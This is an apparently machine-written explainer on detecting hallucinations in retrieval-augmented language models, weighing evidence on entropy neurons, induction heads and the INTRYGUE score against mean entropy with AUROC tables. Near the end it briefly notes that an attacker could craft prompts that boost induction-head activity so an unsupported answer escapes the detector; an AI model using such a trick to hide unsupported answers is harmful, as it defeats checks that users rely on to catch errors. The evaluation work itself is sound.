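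This is good evidence that the connection exists outside GPT-2 Small and in more natural text, but "overall activation" doesn't measure the neurons' effect on the final normalisation. Bazarova and colleagues measured the length of the activation vector, which ignores the directions in which the neurons write. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 and output vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions. The activation vector has a length of 5, but together the neurons add a vector of length 1 to the residual stream. If ablation switches off the first neuron, the length of the activation vector falls to 4, while the length of the vector added to the residual stream rises from 1 to 4.

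A separate experiment shows that the neurons do raise entropy as a group. Fixing the top 30 entropy neurons at their average activations substantially lowered the entropy of the answers on CoQA, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had no significant effect. Bazarova and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with the normalisation divisor frozen, so some of the effect may come from changes to individual logits.

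#### The neurons offset only part of the confidence

Ablating induction heads raises entropy. If these heads both lower entropy by copying and raise it through entropy neurons, ablation removes both effects, so copying must lower entropy more than the neurons raise it.

Suppose an answer would have an entropy of 1.0 without the induction heads, their copying lowers it by 0.6, and the entropy neurons add back 0.2, leaving 0.6. Ablating the heads would then raise the entropy to 1.0, and removing the neurons' contribution would lower it to 0.4. Bazarova and colleagues observed changes in both of these directions. The neurons make the copied answer look less certain, but it still looks more certain than it would without copying.

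### Do the neurons cause false alarms?

Higher entropy on correct answers lowers the AUROC of entropy as a warning score only if it changes how the answers rank. For example, a supported answer might have an entropy of 0.4 without the neurons, and an unsupported one 0.5. If the neurons add 0.2 to both, the unsupported answer still scores higher. If they add 0.2 to the supported answer but only 0.05 to the unsupported one, the supported answer scores higher, at 0.6 compared with 0.55.

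There is some reason to expect this unequal effect, since the entropy neurons tend to be more active when the induction heads are, and the induction heads tend to be more active in supported answers. But the ablations by Bazarova and colleagues show only that the neurons could cause false alarms. Ablating the entropy neurons while the model answers, and checking whether entropy then separates the two kinds of answer better, would settle whether they do, but Bazarova and colleagues don't report this experiment.

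Their closest evidence comes from CoQA answers flagged as hallucinated by mean entropy but not by SinkRate. For Qwen3-8B, only 8.1% of these flags were right. This is partly because only 14.6% of the model's CoQA answers were hallucinated, so even random flags would have been right only about one time in seven. The comparison also can't show why entropy was high. A model may be sure of the answer but undecided between wordings such as "Paris" and "In Paris".

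#### Evidence of the opposite problem

Other research on RAG has found that uncertainty scores are often too low. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested Llama-2-chat 7B on questions about little-known facts and estimated predictive entropy from the probabilities of whole sampled answers. The average was 1.29 without a document, 1.11 with an irrelevant one and 0.34 with the right one. Even an irrelevant document made the model appear more certain, although it did not improve its accuracy.

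This is compatible with the account based on entropy neurons, because a document can lower uncertainty on average while some correct answers still look too uncertain. It also fits the finding that copying raises confidence more than the neurons lower it. But it suggests that wrong answers that look too certain may be at least as serious a problem as correct answers that look too uncertain.

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) offers a different explanation of why these scores fail. The study used perplexity, which is high when the model gives the words of an answer low probability. Perplexity separated answers with inserted unsupported details from faithful answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. But when the model had only one retrieved passage, the AUROC fell to 0.285 for Gemma-3-4B on one dataset and 0.200 for Qwen2.5-14B on another, meaning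 that unsupported answers tended to look more certain than supported ones.

With two passages, the AUROC recovered to about 0.75 in both cases. Ansari and Agrahari suggest that when the passage lacks the decisive fact, the model answers from its own knowledge and can be confident in an answer that the passage doesn't support. A second passage gives the model more to copy, so it should not have helped so much if entropy neurons were the main cause of the drop.

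The evidence has its own weaknesses. The figure of 0.200 is imprecise because only seven of the 100 Qwen2.5-14B answers based on one passage were supported. Inserted errors are also easier to detect than natural ones. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported claims, perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.584. Entropy neurons could be part of the reason for this low score.

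### Multiplying entropy by SinkRate

Bazarova and colleagues propose a corrected score, INTRYGUE, which multiplies the two signals:

$$\mathrm{INTRYGUE} = f(s_1,\dots,s_k)\cdot g(e_1,\dots,e_n).$$

The $s$ values are the SinkRates of the top $k$ induction heads, and the $e$ values are the entropies at each of the answer's $n$ tokens. In one version, $f$ and $g$ are both averages. In the other, $f$ returns the lowest SinkRate and $g$ returns the highest entropy. The second version suits long answers, where one bad claim may have little effect on an average.

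If two answers both have an entropy of 0.8 but their SinkRates are 0.2 and 0.6, their scores are 0.16 and 0.48. High entropy therefore raises the score less when the induction heads are active.

Bazarova and colleagues tested INTRYGUE on four benchmarks and six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, but only three of the models had labelled answers for MS MARCO and CNN/DM. The table shows the AUROC for two models tested on all four benchmarks. The CoQA scores are from the averaging version, and the rest are from the other version.

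| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, mean entropy | Mistral-7B, INTRYGUE | Llama-2-7B, mean entropy | Llama-2-7B, INTRYGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| CNN/DM (news summaries) | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| XSum (very brief summaries) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CoQA (short answers) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The gain on MS MARCO is large. On CoQA, INTRYGUE scored within 0.01 of mean entropy for five of the six models, all but Llama-2-7B. Differences that small mean little, because results typically varied by 0.03 to 0.07 between random splits of the data. INTRYGUE isn't always the best detector. For Llama-2-13B on MS MARCO, it scored 0.73, while Lookback Lens, an earlier method that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far, scored 0.76.

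#### Where the improvement comes from

A better score would support the proposed mechanism if the improvement came from undoing the effect of entropy neurons. But SinkRate is also a detector by itself, and a combination of two imperfect detectors often outperforms both. The next table gives the AUROC of each signal alone and of their product.

| Benchmark and model | Lowest SinkRate | Highest entropy | Product |
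|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Mistral-7B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| MS MARCO, Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| MS MARCO, Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CoQA, Llama-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| CoQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| CoQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

On MS MARCO, SinkRate alone does nearly as well as the product of entropy and SinkRate, so most of the product's improvement over entropy could come from SinkRate even if entropy neurons played no part. Ablating the neurons by fixing them at their average activations would also help test this. If multiplying by SinkRate mainly corrects for the neurons' activity, it should improve on entropy much less after the ablation.

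Answer length may also contribute, because a longer answer has more chances to include an unsupported claim and its maximum token entropy is likely to be higher just from having more tokens. Ansari and Agrahari matched supported and unsupported answers by length for this reason, but Bazarova and colleagues don't report how well length alone would predict hallucination.

One of their results makes this a real concern. A version that switches between the two formulas at a certain answer length reached 0.84 for Mistral-7B on MS MARCO, compared with 0.77 and 0.71 for the separate formulas. The two formulas produce numbers on different scales, so the switch itself could be giving long answers higher scores.

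#### Where the score can mislead

An answer can be well supported by a document without being copied from it. About one in ten CoQA answers is a plain "yes" or "no", and induction heads may contribute little when the model produces one. On these answers, INTRYGUE had a higher false alarm rate than mean entropy, at 0.43 versus 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 versus 0.38 for Mistral-7B.

The score also needs the model's attention weights, which companies don't normally provide for models available only online. Bazarova and colleagues add that an attacker might hide an unsupported answer by writing a prompt that makes the induction heads more active.

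INTRYGUE is meant to measure faithfulness to the documents, not truth. If the search returns a page with the wrong date and the model copies that date, the induction heads are active and the uncertainty score is low, even though the answer is wrong.
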